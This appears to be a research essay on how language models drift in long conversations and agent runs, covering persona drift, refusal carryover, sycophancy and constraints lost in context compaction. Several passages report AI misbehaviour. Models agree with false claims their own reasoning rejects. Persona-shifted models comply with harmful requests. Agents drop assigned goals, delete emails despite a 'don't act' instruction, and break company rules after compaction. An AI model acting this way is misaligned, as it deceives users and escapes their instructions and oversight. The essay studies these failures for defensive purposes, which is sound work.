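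Newer models still have the problem. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team found that the loss had shrunk from 39% to 33% in models from GPT-5 onward, and that some lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on five models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the loss ranged from 0.14 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.22 for the much smaller Qwen3-14B, with Grok 4.5 at 0.16.

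Replacing all the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and having it write the final answer again raised scores by only 0.03 on average, about a seventh of the average loss. Scores rose by 0.22 on tasks that require calls to other software but fell by 0.13 on programming. A model's earlier replies can contain useful work as well as bad guesses, so this comparison doesn't isolate the harm from the guesses.

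Training can remove most of the loss, at least in small models. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to answer a request split across several messages as they would if it came in one. The models then reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. Each model learned from its own single-message answers, so it already had the ability to give them. Those answers are the nearest thing to default behavior in this setting, so the untrained models had moved away from their default over the conversation.

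*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) contains examples that fit reversion more easily. In one, a user mentions having high blood pressure and wanting to lose weight, then later asks for a weekly exercise plan to follow with a partner who has asthma and wants to build muscle. Before additional training with reinforcement learning, the model answered the latest message but neglected the weight-loss goal. After the training, it passed five of eight attempts, and those five were the only ones in which the goal appeared in its reasoning.

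Across three such test items, the untrained model mentioned a relevant earlier fact in its reasoning in 18 of 24 attempts, yet failed all 24. As in DriftBench, the information was available but didn't determine the answer. If these answers closely resemble what the model writes when it sees only the last message, that would be evidence of a return to the default. This comparison would be easy to add to any of these benchmarks.

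## Pulls from the user and from the model's own earlier answers

In the therapy-like and philosophical conversations that Lu and colleagues ran without a system prompt, models moved away from their default behavior. If conversations pulled models back to that default, these models should have stayed at it, since they started with no persona to lose.

### How the Assistant Axis works

At each layer, a transformer represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Lu and colleagues recorded these in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B while each model played 275 roles, from editor and consultant to ghost and leviathan. In every role, the model answered the same 240 questions, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work. Another model screened out replies that didn't fit the role. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations over the remaining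 replies to get one vector per role, and did the same for answers the model gave as itself. The Assistant Axis is the difference

$$v = \bar h_{\text{Assistant}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \bar h_r$$

where $\bar h_r$ is the average for role $r$ and $R$ is the number of roles. A reply's position is the projection of its activations onto $v$, so a high value means that the model is in a state typical of its default character.

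The axis seems to capture a distinction that is already important in the models. When Lu and colleagues looked for the direction along which the roles differ most, they found one close to $v$. Evaluators and consultants were at one end, ghosts and bards were at the other, and the default Assistant was almost at one extreme. Pushing a model's activations away from the Assistant also changed its behavior. When playing a debugger, Qwen normally gave its name as Qwen, but after a push it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

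A low position on the axis shows that a model has left its default, but not what character it has moved toward. In one test, models played a role for one turn and then received a harmful request. They complied more often the further they were from the Assistant, but models playing a demon complied more than models playing an angel, even though the two roles were about equally far away. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a later study of the same contrast, uses such an axis only for measurement.

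The scale may also vary by language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compared axes from about 30 languages using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The non-Chinese axes had an average similarity of 0.79 with one another, but the Chinese axis averaged 0.51 with them.

### What moves a model along the axis

In Lu and colleagues' conversations, Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 played the user. Requests for a bounded task, a technical explanation or an edit kept the models near the Assistant end. Users moved them away from it by confiding something painful, asking for a particular authorial voice, or pressing them to describe their inner experience. In one conversation, the user kept insisting that Qwen was doing more than matching patterns. Qwen hedged at first but later called the user "a pioneer of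 the new kind of mind".

Coding conversations may have looked stable partly because they lasted no more than 15 turns. Ding and colleagues tested 23 models in much longer coding sessions and found substantial drift in some of them.

Lu and colleagues converted 15,000 user messages into embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning, and used them to predict the position of each model reply. The embeddings explained 53% to 77% of the variance in position, but only 10% of the variance in the change from the previous reply. Lu and colleagues concluded that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on its previous position.

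The 10% is weak evidence about earlier turns, because it would be low even if they had no influence at all. Suppose the latest message explains a share $R^2$ of the variance in position, and the rest is independent noise. If the positions that consecutive messages call for have a correlation of $r$, the latest message explains this share of the variance in the change:

$$R^2_{\text{change}} = \frac{R^2\,(1-r)^2}{2\,(1 - r R^2)}$$

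With $R^2 = 0.65$ and unrelated messages, this is about a third. With $r = 0.56$, which is plausible for messages in one conversation, it is 10%.

But a model with a long memory could produce similar figures. The user's messages respond to the model's earlier replies, so they contain information about those replies. Sending the fifteenth message in a fresh chat would help distinguish these explanations. If the new reply matches the original, the preceding conversation didn't affect it.

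In that case, the model hardly changes during a therapy-like conversation. The user confides more and more, and the model answers each message much as it would have if that message had come first. Its replies move away from its average Assistant reply but still follow its default behavior, which includes how it responds to a person in distress.

Lu and colleagues also describe a conversation in which the model returned to the Assistant range. The user began by telling Qwen to be an information broker who helps with insider trading, which put it far from the Assistant end. The user then asked for ordinary advice and explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and the model gradually moved back. When the user next asked how to obtain a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions.

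They interpret this as evidence of an "Assistant attractor", which fits the finding that practical requests sped up the loss of assigned personas. But Qwen's position rose when the user wanted an explanation and fell when the user asked about the broker's background. The return may therefore have depended on the questions, and it might never have happened if the user had kept asking about the broker's life.

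### Whether models return to characters from pretraining

A model that stops behaving like the Assistant could be returning to characters it learned in pretraining. This is possible only if those characters survive post-training, and there is good evidence that they do. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in the activations of OLMo 3 7B that correspond to traits such as evil and sycophancy. The earliest usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Adding directions from early pretraining to the finished chat model's activations still brought out the traits.

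Post-training weakened some of these effects. Most of the reduction for evil and sycophancy came from direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates such personas and post-training mainly adjusts how strongly the model expresses them.

*Many Are My Names* supports the same conclusion. It reports that internal features separating the Assistant from a story's narration also move the model between the Assistant and a role-played persona. A chat model may therefore play a character partly through the mechanisms it uses to write fiction.

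However, the Assistant also comes partly from pretraining. Lu and colleagues took the axis from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to shift the base models' activations as those models completed openings such as "My job is to". Shifting them toward the Assistant end made the completions describe therapists and consultants more often and people with a religious purpose less often. Both ends of the axis therefore correspond to characters from pretraining text, so moving from one end to the other isn't in itself a return to pretraining.

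They also ran the base version of Gemma on the role-playing replies that the post-trained version had written. The main direction along which the roles differed was almost the same in both models, with a cosine similarity of 0.93. This shows that the base model represents the difference between an Assistant and a bard, but it doesn't show which of them the model would tend to write.

One could test for a return to pretraining text by having the base model continue the same therapy conversations and checking whether the chat model's replies become more like the base model's. Even if they do, the conversation itself could explain the similarity, as with the opinions in the long coding session.

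### Keeping a model near its default

Activation capping prevents a model from going too far from the Assistant end. Wherever it applies the cap, the software replaces the activations $h$ with

$$h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

where $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the position along the axis, $v$ has length 1 and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed. If $\tau$ is 10 and the model is at 4, the formula adds 6 units of $v$ and brings it to 10. If the model is at 12, nothing changes.

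Lu and colleagues set $\tau$ near the average position of the model's ordinary Assistant replies and applied the cap at several neighboring layers. This reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that use a persona to elicit them, without lowering scores on tests of mathematics, knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's summary gives the reduction as roughly 50%.

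Lu and colleagues also replayed the conversation about the "new kind of mind" with the same user messages and the cap in place. This time Qwen answered cautiously and didn't encourage the user's beliefs. Position on the axis therefore affects what the model says and isn't just a by-product of the topic. But the need for a cap also suggests that the default exerts little pull of its own in such conversations. They describe models as only "loosely" tethered to the Assistant. Their evidence comes from simulated users and three open models without reasoning, so newer models may be more stable.

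### How quickly carryover fades

A model's own answers can also keep it away from its default, or keep it there. Simhi and colleagues treat a conversation as a chain with two states, such as refusing and not refusing. Let $a$ be the probability that a refusal follows a refusal, and $b$ the probability that a non-refusal follows a non-refusal. The transition matrix is

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} a & 1-a \\ 1-b & b \end{pmatrix}$$

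Their measure of carryover, $a+b$, is the trace of this matrix, meaning the sum of its diagonal entries. If the model has a probability $p_t$ of refusing at turn $t$, then

$$p_{t+1} = a\,p_t + (1-b)(1-p_t) = (1-b) + (a+b-1)\,p_t$$

Now take two conversations that are identical except that the model refused in one and answered in the other. At each later turn, the gap between their refusal probabilities is multiplied by

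$$\lambda_2 = a+b-1$$

This is the second eigenvalue of the matrix (the first is always 1), so the trace equals $1+\lambda_2$.

On SORRY-Bench, a collection of mostly harmful requests, $a$ averaged 0.90 and $b$ averaged 0.67 across three open models. The trace was therefore 1.57, compared with 1.59 on a second set of such requests. The table shows how quickly the gap would close.

| | Trace | 1 turn later | 2 turns later | 3 turns later | 5 turns later |
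|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals on SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 57 points | 32 points | 19 points | 6 points |
| Average of all datasets | 1.31 | 31 points | 10 points | 3 points | 0.3 points |
| Wrong answers to trivia questions | 1.12 | 12 points | 1.4 points | 0.2 points | under 0.1 points |

In this model, both conversations end up with the same refusal rate, $(1-b)/(2-a-b)$, or about 77% on SORRY-Bench. Carryover makes them reach that rate more slowly, much as extra data slowed the coin flippers without changing where they ended up. But the final rate may not be the model's default, because each conversation opened with a scripted example, and in the refusal datasets the assistant in that example refused.

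The chain probably underestimates how long carryover lasts, because it is based only on the latest answer. Simhi and colleagues found that answers two and three turns back also had an effect, though a much smaller one. A persona that has appeared in every reply for 50 rounds could therefore be harder to dislodge than the table suggests.

### Carryover or similar questions?

Because Simhi and colleagues put similar questions next to each other, these traces could be high even without carryover. Suppose a model refuses half of the questions 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, regardless of what came before. If questions of each kind always follow one another, then a refusal follows a refusal with probability

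$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9^2 + 0.5 \times 0.1^2}{0.5} = 0.82$$

By symmetry, the same is true of non-refusals. The trace is 1.64 without any carryover, higher than either of the values measured for refusals.

When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions, the average trace fell from 1.31 to 1.06, and the traces for the two refusal datasets fell to 1.09 and 1.04. They take this to mean that carryover depends on a coherent topic and "dissolves" without one. But we'd also expect this drop if most of the original effect came from similar questions. The remaining 0.06 above 1 is better evidence of carryover, since there is no reason to expect randomly ordered neighbors to resemble each other.

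Simhi and colleagues also ran a check that held the questions fixed, using only Llama 3.1 8B. They reduced each dataset to 200 questions, so that many came up repeatedly, and kept the ones that had followed both kinds of answer. The two probabilities summed to between 1.03 and 1.20, with an average of 1.10. For refusals, the sums were 1.17 and 1.05. These figures could still be slightly too high if the questions most likely to draw a refusal also followed refusals more often.

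The same question sometimes received both kinds of answer in different conversations. This happened for 8% to 33% of repeated questions, depending on the dataset and the order of the questions. The model always chose its most probable next word, so the differences must have come from the conversation history rather than chance. But we can't tell from this result whether the model was repeating its previous behavior or reacting to something else in the conversation.

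Carryover is therefore real, but in these experiments it probably adds about 10 points from one turn to the next, not 31. With an eigenvalue of 0.1, only one point would remain after two turns.

Simhi and colleagues also offer a geometric explanation. They measured the angle between a model's average activations when it showed a behavior and when it didn't. The angle was larger for behaviors with a higher trace, and they suggest that a large angle traps the model in its current state. But when they shuffled the questions, the traces fell almost to 1 while the angles hardly changed, so a large angle evidently isn't enough to trap a model.

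In the two closed models tested, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the traces for factual questions and sycophancy ranged from 0.99 to 1.40. These traces also came from questions in the sorted order, so the same doubt applies.

### Opinions after debates and long reading

Carryover preserves a model's earlier positions, but new material in the conversation can change them. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen et al., 2025) asked models for their positions before and after a task. Some models spent ten rounds debating another model or listening to its attempts to persuade them. The topics were moral dilemmas and whether to help with a questionable request. Others answered 51 survey questions on issues such as gun control before and after reading political texts of up to 80,000 words or researching the subject themselves. The table shows the percentage of stated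 positions that shifted.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 | 10.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 | 9.5 |

The models had no assigned persona, so their first answers were their defaults, and every shift was a move away from them. Some positions might have changed just from asking again, so the direction of the shifts is better evidence than their number. After reading a text, the models shifted their stated positions toward its side, whether it was conservative or progressive, which a pull toward a single prior can't explain. The conservative texts had more effect, probably because the models started out leaning progressive and had more room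 to move toward conservative positions.

In the debates, a partner's influence can easily look like a return to trained caution. Claude often refused the questionable requests, and Geng and colleagues suggest that its refusals helped lead its partners to treat the requests as harmful. A partner that switched from agreeing to help to refusing would be leaving its own default and adopting Claude's, even though it would seem to be falling back on its safety training.

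In persuasion, most of the change in stated positions came in the early rounds, which also doesn't resemble a slow loss of influence as the conversation gets longer. Actions changed more gradually. Geng and colleagues measured actions by giving the models tasks in which each option implied a position, such as choosing a restaurant when the issue was veganism. After the debates, 41% of GPT-5's actions and 55% of its stated positions had shifted, compared with 40% and 25% for Claude. An experiment that tracks only stated positions can therefore miss changes in actions.

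To find out which parts of the reading caused the shifts, Geng and colleagues blanked out the sentences most closely related to each survey question. Grok 4's positions shifted in 90% of cases after it read a selection of conservative texts in full, and in 83% to 90% of cases with up to 200 sentences blanked out. They conclude that the general framing matters more than specific information on the topic. But 200 sentences are about 5% of an 80,000-word book, assuming 20 words per sentence, so plenty of relevant argument may have remained.

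AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary by one of the researchers, describes Grok 4 as "trained" on the conservative texts, though the model had only read them in its context. The summary also notes that more capable models often shifted further. Larger models were better at keeping a persona in long conversations. Both results make sense if these models rely more on their context, whether that is an instruction to be Gaston or a book of political philosophy.

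### Giving in to a persistent user

Users can also change a model's answers without offering a good reason. This is an example of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even at the expense of the truth. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 play a user who firmly believes something false and keeps arguing for it over as many as 25 turns. In one conversation, the user believed that stoplights use weight sensors in the road to detect cars. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal and kept to that answer for 11 turns, but then agreed with the user.

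The table covers 100 questions with a false premise. A conversation ended as soon as the model collapsed, meaning it stated the false belief as a general truth in its own voice. The last two columns count new collapses among the conversations still going.

| Model | Collapsed by turn 5 | Collapsed by turn 25 | New in turns 6–10 | New in turns 21–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 42 of 49 | 0 of 3 |
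| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 26 of 50 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 20 of 58 | 2 of 28 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 20 of 75 | 7 of 42 |

The percentages include two to eight questions per model where the first answer already lacked the correct position. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, and it agreed with a human rater on 88 of 100 turns.

Tang and colleagues emphasize that the collapse rate keeps rising as conversations get longer, but the rate is cumulative, so it can only rise. A model with a constant 5% chance of giving in at each turn would have collapsed in 23% of conversations by turn 5 and 72% by turn 25. For all four models, conversations that had not yet collapsed were less likely to do so in turns 21–25 than in turns 6–10. Perhaps the models gave in early on the questions where they were least sure, leaving those where they would never give in. Or perhaps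 each time a model defended its answer, it became more likely to do so again, which would be carryover toward the correct answer.

DeepSeek had collapsed in 50% of conversations by turn 5 when the simulated user responded to its arguments, but in only 20% when the user followed a fixed script. The model's position weakened after 44% of turns with emotional appeals and 22% of turns with plain disagreement. Part of this difference may come from timing, because the simulated user chose when to use each tactic. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), ten turns of rebuttals also made models more likely to adopt the user's view, particularly when the rebuttals drew heavily on the user's language and experience.

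Not every change of mind is sycophantic. *FIGS* (2026) criticizes SYCON-Bench, an earlier test, for counting any change as a failure and never giving the model a valid reason to change. A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score. This problem matters less for *SPINE*, where the user is always wrong, but even then a model could reasonably become a little less certain if a user reports relevant experience.

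The models' written reasoning suggests that they usually hadn't been persuaded. Tang and colleagues checked the reasoning at the moment of collapse in the models that expose it. On the false premises, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 83% of cases for DeepSeek and Gemini and 50% for Claude. In the stoplight conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but the reply left the note out. The models that could restate the constraints they were breaking showed a similar gap.

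These collapses are the opposite of reversion as defined for personas, since the model moves away from its default answer, which was correct. But giving in to an insistent user could itself be a trained habit that only appears when someone insists. If so, the conversation brings out part of the model's default behavior that a single question can't.

All four models gave in less often when the false belief was a stereotype about a group of people, with collapse rates of 20% to 62% by turn 25. Tang and colleagues suspect this is because safety training penalizes endorsing stereotypes, while no comparable training teaches models to defend a fact against a persistent user. If so, the default resists the user's pull where post-training has specifically reinforced it. They also tested OLMo 3 7B before and after post-training, but this didn't settle the question. The base version often got stuck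 repeating one reply, which counted as standing firm whenever it contained the correct position.

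## Drift in long-running agents

An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as running a program or searching the web. The model requests an action, software carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses its next action. This loop can run for hours without a user, and most of what the model reads is then its own past actions and their results. If rereading its own output pulls a model back toward its trained habits, the effect should be easiest to see in agents.

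### When an agent's history becomes a chain

An agent's input grows with every step, as *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) describes, because the software adds each new message and response to the history. While this history fits in the context window, each step resembles a turn in an ordinary conversation. Once the history $H$ passes a set length, the software has a model summarize it:

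$$\hat{H} = \text{LLM}(H \oplus p_c)$$

Here $p_c$ is the request for a summary, added to the end of the history. The summary then replaces the history, a step that developers call compaction. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), the model no longer receives the information that compaction discards in later steps of the session. The table compares the ways an agent can continue with the coin examples.

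| What happens | What the next call reads | Closest coin example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes another step | Everything so far | Full history |
| The software compacts the history | A summary, usually with the system prompt | Chain, with an anchor for anything in the system prompt |
| Another model takes over with the transcript | Everything so far, though another model wrote it | Full history |
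| A fresh session starts from notes | The notes and any instructions supplied with them | Chain, with an anchor if those include the original instructions |

An agent that can reread source files or emails also gets outside data, like new flips of the real coin. So the chain theory applies to an agent only at certain moments, and only to information that exists nowhere else.

### A fund manager with two possible goals

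Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested agents that kept their full history. The agent managed a portfolio for a fictional firm, Apex Capital, and its system prompt gave it a goal, either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each stock suited only one goal. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received emails and news stories that contained arguments for the other goal but no instructions to change.

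Their main measure of drift is

$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \phi_b - \phi_e$$

where $\phi_e$ is the share of its budget that the agent put into stocks that suited its goal, and $\phi_b$ is the share in a run without pressure. If the shares are 60% and 80%, the score is 0.2. Negative values count as zero. A second score measures inaction, meaning a failure to sell stocks that no longer suit the goal.

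With a brief statement of the goal, four models had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9 on the profit goal, so they put less than a tenth of their budget into profitable stocks. On the emissions goal, they kept at least a quarter of it out of low-emission stocks. Unless they left much of the money unspent, which also counts as drift, they bought more low-emission stock when their goal was profit than when it was low emissions. Reversion to a shared default of buying some of each kind of stock could explain drift in both directions, but it can't explain this reversal, while emails arguing in opposite directions can.

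A firmer prompt, which called the goal the agent's "one and only goal", nearly eliminated this drift. Arike and colleagues then made the task harder. The agent first had to pursue profit, for up to 64 quarters, as a means to its real goal of cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's later purchases showed no drift in any of 240 runs, even after more than 90,000 tokens of pursuing profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters.

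To find out why longer first phases caused more drift, the researchers replaced the first phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower for every model, except for Claude 3.5 Haiku's failures to sell, so distance from the instruction explains little of the drift. The researchers then kept the user's messages but replaced all the agent's replies and tool calls with random text. The more of these exchanges the history contained, the more the agents drifted.

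Arike and colleagues conclude that agents match the pattern of their past actions, but they call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations with the original results weren't statistically significant. Also, an agent that keeps writing random text in their test can't buy anything, so it gets the maximum drift score without having adopted the other goal. The result shows that models copy their past behavior, but copying may not explain why they moved toward profit in the original runs.

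### Newer agents that inherit another agent's drift

Arike and colleagues also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet continue from GPT-4o mini's history, and it began to buy the wrong stocks. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, built their main experiment around this kind of takeover. They compared GPT-4o mini with GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Qwen3-235B, and two versions each of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, one standard and one that reasons in writing before it acts. Their score depends on the current portfolio:

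$$GD_t = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{B_{\text{system}} - B_{\text{misaligned}}}{B_{\text{total}}}$$

The score is based on the money in stocks that suit the goal, the money in stocks that don't, and the total. It is 0 if all the money is in stocks that suit the goal and 1 if none is. An agent that corrects its portfolio can return to 0.

| Test | Consistently followed the goal | Drifted in at least some runs |
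|---|---|---|
| Own history, 30 quarters of pressure | All seven newer models | GPT-4o mini |
| Takeover of GPT-4o mini's history after 30 quarters | GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini | The other five |
| Takeover after a 16-quarter first phase with a different goal | GPT-5.1, Gemini with reasoning | The other five |
| Takeover after a 32-quarter first phase with a different goal | GPT-5.1 | The other six |

In the first takeover test, Qwen and the standard Gemini generally increased the drift from the moment they took over. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but had trouble pursuing it.

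This favors carryover from the history over reversion to the model's own default. Qwen had spent 30 quarters under the same kind of pressure without drifting, and reversion should have appeared then. It drifted only when it read a history of another agent drifting, so the history's content mattered more than its length.

But the newer models inherited GPT-4o mini's portfolio as well as its actions. They also inherited messages from other people praising its drift, which the simulation sent once an agent had drifted. In the 32-quarter test, most of the newer models spent new money correctly but didn't sell the old stocks, even though the prompt required it. That looks more like leaving inherited holdings alone than copying a goal. Giving a model the same portfolio without the transcript would distinguish these explanations.

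In a further test, which involved no other model, each agent pursued profit for 15 quarters before the experimenters rewrote its system prompt to make low emissions the goal. Qwen and the standard Claude consistently kept pursuing profit, the reasoning version of Claude usually switched to the new goal, and the GPT and Gemini models reliably switched. In some models, the old behavior continued for ten quarters after the instruction that produced it was removed. The agents also saw emails in favor of profit during those quarters, so their history wasn't the only influence.

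Menon and colleagues ran a smaller study in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Messages and patient deaths pushed it to prioritize by medical need instead. I expect an uninstructed model would also prioritize by need, so the pressure probably pushed the agent toward its default, which should make reversion easy. Yet most of the newer models kept to the insurance rule for 45 steps, and most returned to it after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Nobody ran the agents without a rule, so their default is unknown.

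### Errors that make further errors more likely

If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$ and never recovers from a mistake, it completes $t$ steps with probability $p^t$. At 99% accuracy per step, this probability falls below one half after 69 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that per-step accuracy also falls as a task goes on. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total of the numbers. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but its chance of having made no mistake fell below one half within 15 turns.

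"The Illusion of Diminishing Returns" tests the effect of mistakes separately from the effect of length. It uses artificial histories in which a chosen share of the running totals is wrong, and measures accuracy at turn 100. An answer counted as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. With error-free histories, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect. The models did worse as the share of errors rose, and larger models were no less affected. These models could do the task in a fresh chat, so the errors moved them away from their default behavior.

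This "self-conditioning" needn't run out of control. Suppose the chance of an error is a basic rate $e_0$ plus a fraction $c$ of the share of past turns that were wrong. The share of errors then settles at

$$f^* = \frac{e_0}{1-c}$$

With a basic rate of 1%, the error rate levels off at 2% if $c = 0.5$ and at 10% if $c = 0.9$. Real models may not behave this simply, but the example shows how carryover can multiply the error rate without making it grow indefinitely.

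Reasoning models seem to avoid the effect on this task. At turn 100, Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were equally accurate whether their earlier answers had all been wrong or all correct. Sinha and colleagues saw that the reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers, and suggest that reinforcement learning may also make models aim for success instead of continuing the text. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step didn't remove the effect, but showing them only the most recent turns reduced it, which suggests that a longer history doesn't protect a model from its errors. The trading results suggest that reasoning doesn't protect agents from every kind of carryover.

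An error can also persist without causing new ones. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B number each record it processed, without reasoning. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval added 10 to one number in the model's history, it kept counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs, even though it could have recounted the records. When each later message began with the true count, the model corrected itself within two steps in all 20 runs.

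Small models may even repeat an action that has just failed. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that a second copy of a failed tool call in the history made another repetition roughly 28 times as likely. When a description of the failure replaced the exact call, the most probable next action was no longer a repeat for any model tested. The wording of the call apparently affected the next action more than the information that it had failed.

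Larger search agents have a milder version of this problem. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), a Qwen agent always changed its strategy when it had no history, but did so 87% of the time after a neutral history and 23.5% of the time after an equally long history of unproductive work. Seven other models showed much smaller effects, of 4 to 17 percentage points, and one showed almost none. The effect did not detectably depend on whose work the history described, which fits the way models picked up GPT-4o mini's drift.

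Agents recover from many of their errors. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents that had already recovered from one error recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of later errors of other types. The earlier recovery may serve as an example to follow, which would be useful carryover. But the gap could also arise because some types of error are easier to fix than others. An error that an agent has recovered from is more likely to be of an easy type, so later errors of the same type are also more likely to be easy.

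In most of these experiments, the mistakes exist only in the transcript. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that a real agent's mistakes also change its surroundings, leaving behind a broken file or the wrong stocks, for example. As its title indicates, removing a mistake from the record can do harm if the damage remains, because the agent then has no record of it.

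### What summaries leave out

Compaction can remove a user's instructions as well as individual mistakes. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs, which takes hours. The first user message contained three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth, even though the summary prompt explicitly requested constraints that should persist.

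Later summaries can't restore a missing rule, as in the rewriting chains, so the loss doesn't show that models have a prior against rules. The loss is also slower than it would be at a constant rate. If every summary lost 31% of the remaining rules, as the first one did, about 2.9 would be missing by the tenth. Some runs must copy the rules forward more reliably than others. Claude Opus 4.6's summaries lacked 0.51 rules on average, compared with 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The figures for later summaries come only from runs with many compactions, so part of the rise in missing rules may come from a changing mix of models.

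Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well on the tasks themselves however often compaction occurred, probably because the agents could reread their files. In 44 coding sessions with real users, summaries dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can see from the code what it was asked to build, but rarely how it was asked to work or what it was told to leave alone. Salle and colleagues didn't find that lost rules caused the cheating they observed, since it began before the first compaction.

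*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an email experiment in which losing a constraint did change behavior. A user asked an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, and added "don't act until I tell you to." The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterward it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had dropped the constraint. Repeating the constraint after compaction lowered the number to 13. One reason deletions continued may be that a summary can also introduce a new instruction. In one session, the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, when the user had only asked for suggestions.

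### Whether agents return to their default after compaction

If compaction turns an agent's history into a chain, an agent that loses an instruction should behave like one that never had it. Wang and colleagues compared the two. They put a constraint, such as a request to draft emails but not send them, at the start of a 100,000-token history, then gave gpt-oss-120b a task in which it could easily break the constraint.

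| What the model read | Followed the constraint |
|---|---|
| Full history without the constraint | 27.8% |
| Full history with the constraint | 73.4% |
| Summary of the history with the constraint | 31.8% |
| Summary, with the constraint added afterwards | 99.7% |

Compaction removed about nine tenths of the constraint's effect, leaving the model close to its unconstrained behavior. These figures exclude unclear responses, which could move either of the two low percentages by several points or more. A better baseline would also have used a summarized history without the constraint, since shortening the history may change behavior by itself. The last row shows that summarizing isn't harmful if the summary keeps the constraint. A short summary with a fresh reminder of the constraint worked better than the full history, in which the constraint was 100,000 tokens away.

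*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) reports a similar comparison on seven models. Each agent had a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and later received a request to break it. No agent broke its rule while the rule was in its history. The table shows how often agents broke the rule in the other two conditions, with 27 episodes in each.

| Model | Never had the rule | After compaction |
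|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 59% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 56% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% |
| All models | 47% | 30% |

The average violation rate after compaction is lower than the baseline partly because some summaries kept the rule. Three other models checked 81 summaries and found the rule missing from 63. Agents broke the rule in 40% of those 63 cases and in none of the other 18. DeepSeek and Kimi broke it more often after compaction than in their baselines, and Chen suggests that a summary can omit the rule while making the pending request seem normal. But these increases could be chance, since each model had 16 episodes after compaction, compared with 10 and 13 without the rule.

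Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for arbitrary company policies, such as a \$100 spending limit, but by only 6 points for rules against actions like deleting a production database or disclosing a social security number. We would expect this difference if models revert to their training priors. Models often refuse such actions by default, so losing the rule changes little.

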